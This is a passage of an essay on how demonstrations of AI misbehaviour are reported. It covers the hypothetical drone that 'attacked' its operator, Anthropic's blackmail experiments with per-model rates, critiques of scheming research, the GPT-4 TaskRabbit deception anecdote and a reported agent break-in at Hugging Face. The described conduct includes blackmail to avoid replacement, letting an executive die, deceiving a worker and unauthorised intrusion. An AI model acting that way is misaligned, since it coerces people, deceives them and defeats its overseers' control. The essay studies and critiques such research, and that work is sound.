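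A few uneventful trials can also mislead people by making a risk seem smaller than it is, as the space shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster misled NASA's managers. If an agent does a million ordinary tasks a month and deletes backups in 1 in 10,000 of them, it will cause about 100 deletions a month. Someone who watches it do 100 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing none.

### The drone that never flew

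In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes the society's summary of his talk, which described a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator gave the final approval. In this account, when the operator told it to spare a site, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

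Nobody in the Air Force had run this test. On 2 June, the society reported that Hamilton had admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

By then the story had spread widely. The society's heading for it was a question about whether Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, was already here. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) traces how people shared a screenshot of the summary. One popular tweet described the attack as a real event, and the word "simulation" appeared only in the attached screenshot. Vice's headline, reproduced in Dillard's *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023), was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test".

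Vice later changed its headline, but the correction didn't reach everyone. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found people still posting the story after the correction, one with the caption "Where were you when they took over?" Serbia's public broadcaster ran it as a real simulation on the day of the correction. SeeCheck's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023) found many news outlets in the region never reported Hamilton's clarification.

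Journalists weren't responsible for the biggest error. Vice's headline included the words "simulated test", and the society had quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". But a few calls could have raised doubts. A BBC reporter spent several hours talking to experts in defence and AI for *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, and all of them were very sceptical. The War Zone asked in its first report why the designers had only deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible.

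The story also omits that the drone would gain by attacking its operator only if its designers let it treat silence as permission. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator approves seven strikes, so the drone earns 70 points. By silencing the operator, the drone could earn 100 points if it may fire whenever nobody objects, but it would earn nothing if every strike needs explicit approval.

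This makes the story a good exercise for engineers, who can learn from it to require explicit approval. Hamilton said the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, since AI systems exploit badly designed rewards. But whoever made up the story also chose its ending, so the story isn't evidence that a real system would find this strategy.

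Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) ended its account of the Air Force's denial by mentioning that industry leaders had just warned of a risk of extinction from AI. The reported test never took place, so it gave readers no reason to believe the warning.

### The executive who didn't exist

Unlike the drone story, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, reports real experiments. Researchers gave 16 AI models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In the main version, they instructed the model to serve American interests. It then read emails showing that the firm was moving away from that goal, that an executive called Kyle would replace the model that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers ran this 100 times with each model and counted how often the model used the affair to blackmail Kyle.

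They also ran a version with the threat of replacement but no conflict over goals, and a control version with neither. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
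| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the threat and the goal conflict led these models to blackmail, and that finding out a secret was not enough by itself. GPT-4.1's results also depended heavily on the details of the scenario, since its blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero once the goal conflict was gone.

Anthropic disclosed how it got such high rates. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They closed off the honest alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive in time. They also put the important facts close together, which may have led models to use the affair because its inclusion suggested it would matter. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use and did not expect it to be common.

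In a further experiment, run 500 times, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic suggests that its tests may therefore understate the danger. That's possible, but the researchers couldn't assign Claude's conclusion at random, and what a model writes about its reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Claude also thought it was in a test about three times as often as it thought the situation was real. Its overall blackmail rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on how often it blackmailed Kyle in the runs in which it reached no conclusion. That is far below the 86% or more in the versions without this instruction.

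### What the coverage left out

Anthropic had described an earlier version of the test in May 2025, in the safety report it released with Claude Opus 4. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, didn't mention a test, but the article explained that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement. It added that when Claude had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

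Shibu (2025), in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, also described the forced choice and gave the 84% rate for that version. But her headline turned this into a prediction about the reader. That mistakenly treats r as the rate in ordinary use, where almost nobody who switches off a chatbot has given it evidence of an affair and left it no other way to object.

In Fortune's June article *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Nolan (2025) quoted Anthropic's main caveats but described DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, when four of the 16 models were at 15% or below. The mistake was easy to make because the first chart in Anthropic's post shows only five popular models, all at 79% or more, and the full chart comes much later. The Jerusalem Post later reported misconduct in as many as 96% of "tested scenarios", when the figure was for repeated runs of one scenario.

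Experts' headlines can also go beyond the evidence. The title of Salib's *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) comes from Anthropic's most extreme test, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Most of the models in the published results did so at least half the time, in a setup that Anthropic calls extremely contrived. But every model faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict with its assigned goal, so the results can't show whether a model acted "to save itself" or to carry out its instructions.

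### Scheming AI and signing apes

The strongest criticism of this kind of research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from inside the UK government's AI Security Institute. It examines studies of "scheming", which means that an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The paper compares these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

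A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs in a few years and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers treated such moments as evidence of language without working out how often apes would produce an apt combination by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

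Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model claimed to have poor eyesight. The report left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes how the historian Yuval Noah Harari later told the story on television as though the model had thought of the plan by itself. Sceptics can also get the details wrong. Quanta corrected its own description of the researchers' role four days after publishing the article.

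Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the experiments' controls. In one study, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, which could mean only that models follow instructions. In another, on cheating at chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as hacks, though these might just have been bad moves. They suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story. If a model also wavers when it has conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to choose, its wavering over a shutdown command is less alarming.

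Finally, they object to words like "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and desires that the experiments haven't established. They think a model playing a part may be like an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but isn't one offstage.

These criticisms fit some studies much better than others, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge. They are right that the blackmail test pushed models towards blackmail, but they don't mention that it had a control version. The control only partly addresses their objection, because it removed both the model's motive and much of the plot. A better comparison would keep the threat and the affair but give the model an honest way to object. Anthropic's remark about Claude's emailed pleas suggests that the blackmail rate would then fall, and it would be useful to report that rate beside the 96%.

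### Does the ape comparison hold up?

*Lessons from a Chimp* argues by analogy, so Hesse's test applies to it too. In the ape studies, hopeful researchers, memorable anecdotes and missing baselines led to a false conclusion, and it's clear why they would. The warning applies to AI studies that have the same faults.

Errors should come to light faster with AI models than with chimpanzees, because anyone can rerun Anthropic's published code and change a single email, whereas Terrace had to spend years with one chimpanzee and hours going through videotapes. AI models also improve every few months, unlike chimpanzees, and Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison does not hold on this point.

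If a trainer prompts a chimpanzee's signs, they don't show that it knows a language. The most important difference with AI agents is that a prompted action can still do harm. If a prompt leads an agent to send a threat or delete a database, the damage is just as real as if the agent had thought of it alone. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical of AI survival instincts, told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm even if they were only role-playing. Whether an agent has goals of its own may matter little to an operator, but it matters more to someone predicting what agents will do when nothing prompts them.

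The ape comparison is also one case among many, so Barnett's complaint about choosing a chimpanzee over a golden retriever applies. Some anecdotes are early signs of a real danger. In 1961, the obstetrician William McBride wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* that correctly linked the drug thalidomide to birth defects from a few cases. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems, so a reader who concludes from the ape comparison that the whole subject will collapse goes further than they do.

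### What demonstrations are good for

A demonstration can turn a claim that is hard to test, such as "An AI system might resist being replaced", into one that people can check, such as "Claude Opus 4 blackmails Kyle in 96 of 100 runs of this prompt". A sceptic can then find out, by editing the prompt, which sentence leads to the blackmail.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the blackmail study by arguing that its purpose was to discover which dangerous behaviours are possible and what brings them out, not how models usually behave. It also proposes measuring how long skilled people need to elicit a behaviour, which is a good idea because a threat that appears after five minutes of ordinary requests is more worrying than one that takes hundreds of rewrites. But the post wrongly claims that every model had a rate above 80%, so even a careful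 defender of the study misremembered its results as more alarming than they were.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems, which much weakened the objection that AI agents exceed their limits only in invented companies. The incident shows that agents can take serious unauthorised actions against real targets, though the rate in ordinary work remains unknown. It doesn't confirm the blackmail study, because OpenAI's agents seem to have been seeking information about a test rather than trying to avoid replacement.

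### What a faithful account must state

An account of a demonstration should start with the set-up, because readers need it to interpret everything else. The set-up includes what instructions the system had, what else it could have done, which steps people carried out for it, and whether the researchers had tuned the test to produce the result. Asking about the set-up would probably have stopped the drone story before it spread, because Hamilton would have had to explain that no test had been run.

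An account should also give the number of trials, which was zero for the drone, and the full range of results, including those from models that behaved well. "Up to 96%" is accurate, but readers can't tell from it whether 16 models all scored above 90% or only one did.

Coverage most often drops the comparison condition, which may be the most informative part. A reader who knows that no model blackmailed Kyle without a threat or a goal conflict can see that the danger depends on the situation, which an operator can try to avoid creating. Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms hardly changed readers' opinions, so a writer short of space should probably cut something else before the comparison.

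Finally, writers should state the limits of the result, including whether anyone has seen the behaviour in real use and which models the result covers. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so writers shouldn't quote the 96% as a fact about current models.

All of this fits in a paragraph:

In 2025, Anthropic had 16 AI models handle email at a fictional company. Each model read that an executive who opposed its assigned goal was about to replace it, and that he was having an affair. The researchers had tuned the emails to encourage blackmail and removed honest alternatives. In 100 runs per model, the blackmail rate ranged from 0% to 96% across models. No model blackmailed him when there was no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

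A headline has less room, but it can still include the two facts that most change the meaning. For example, "AI models blackmailed a fictional boss in a test that left few alternatives" is shorter than the headline Fortune used.
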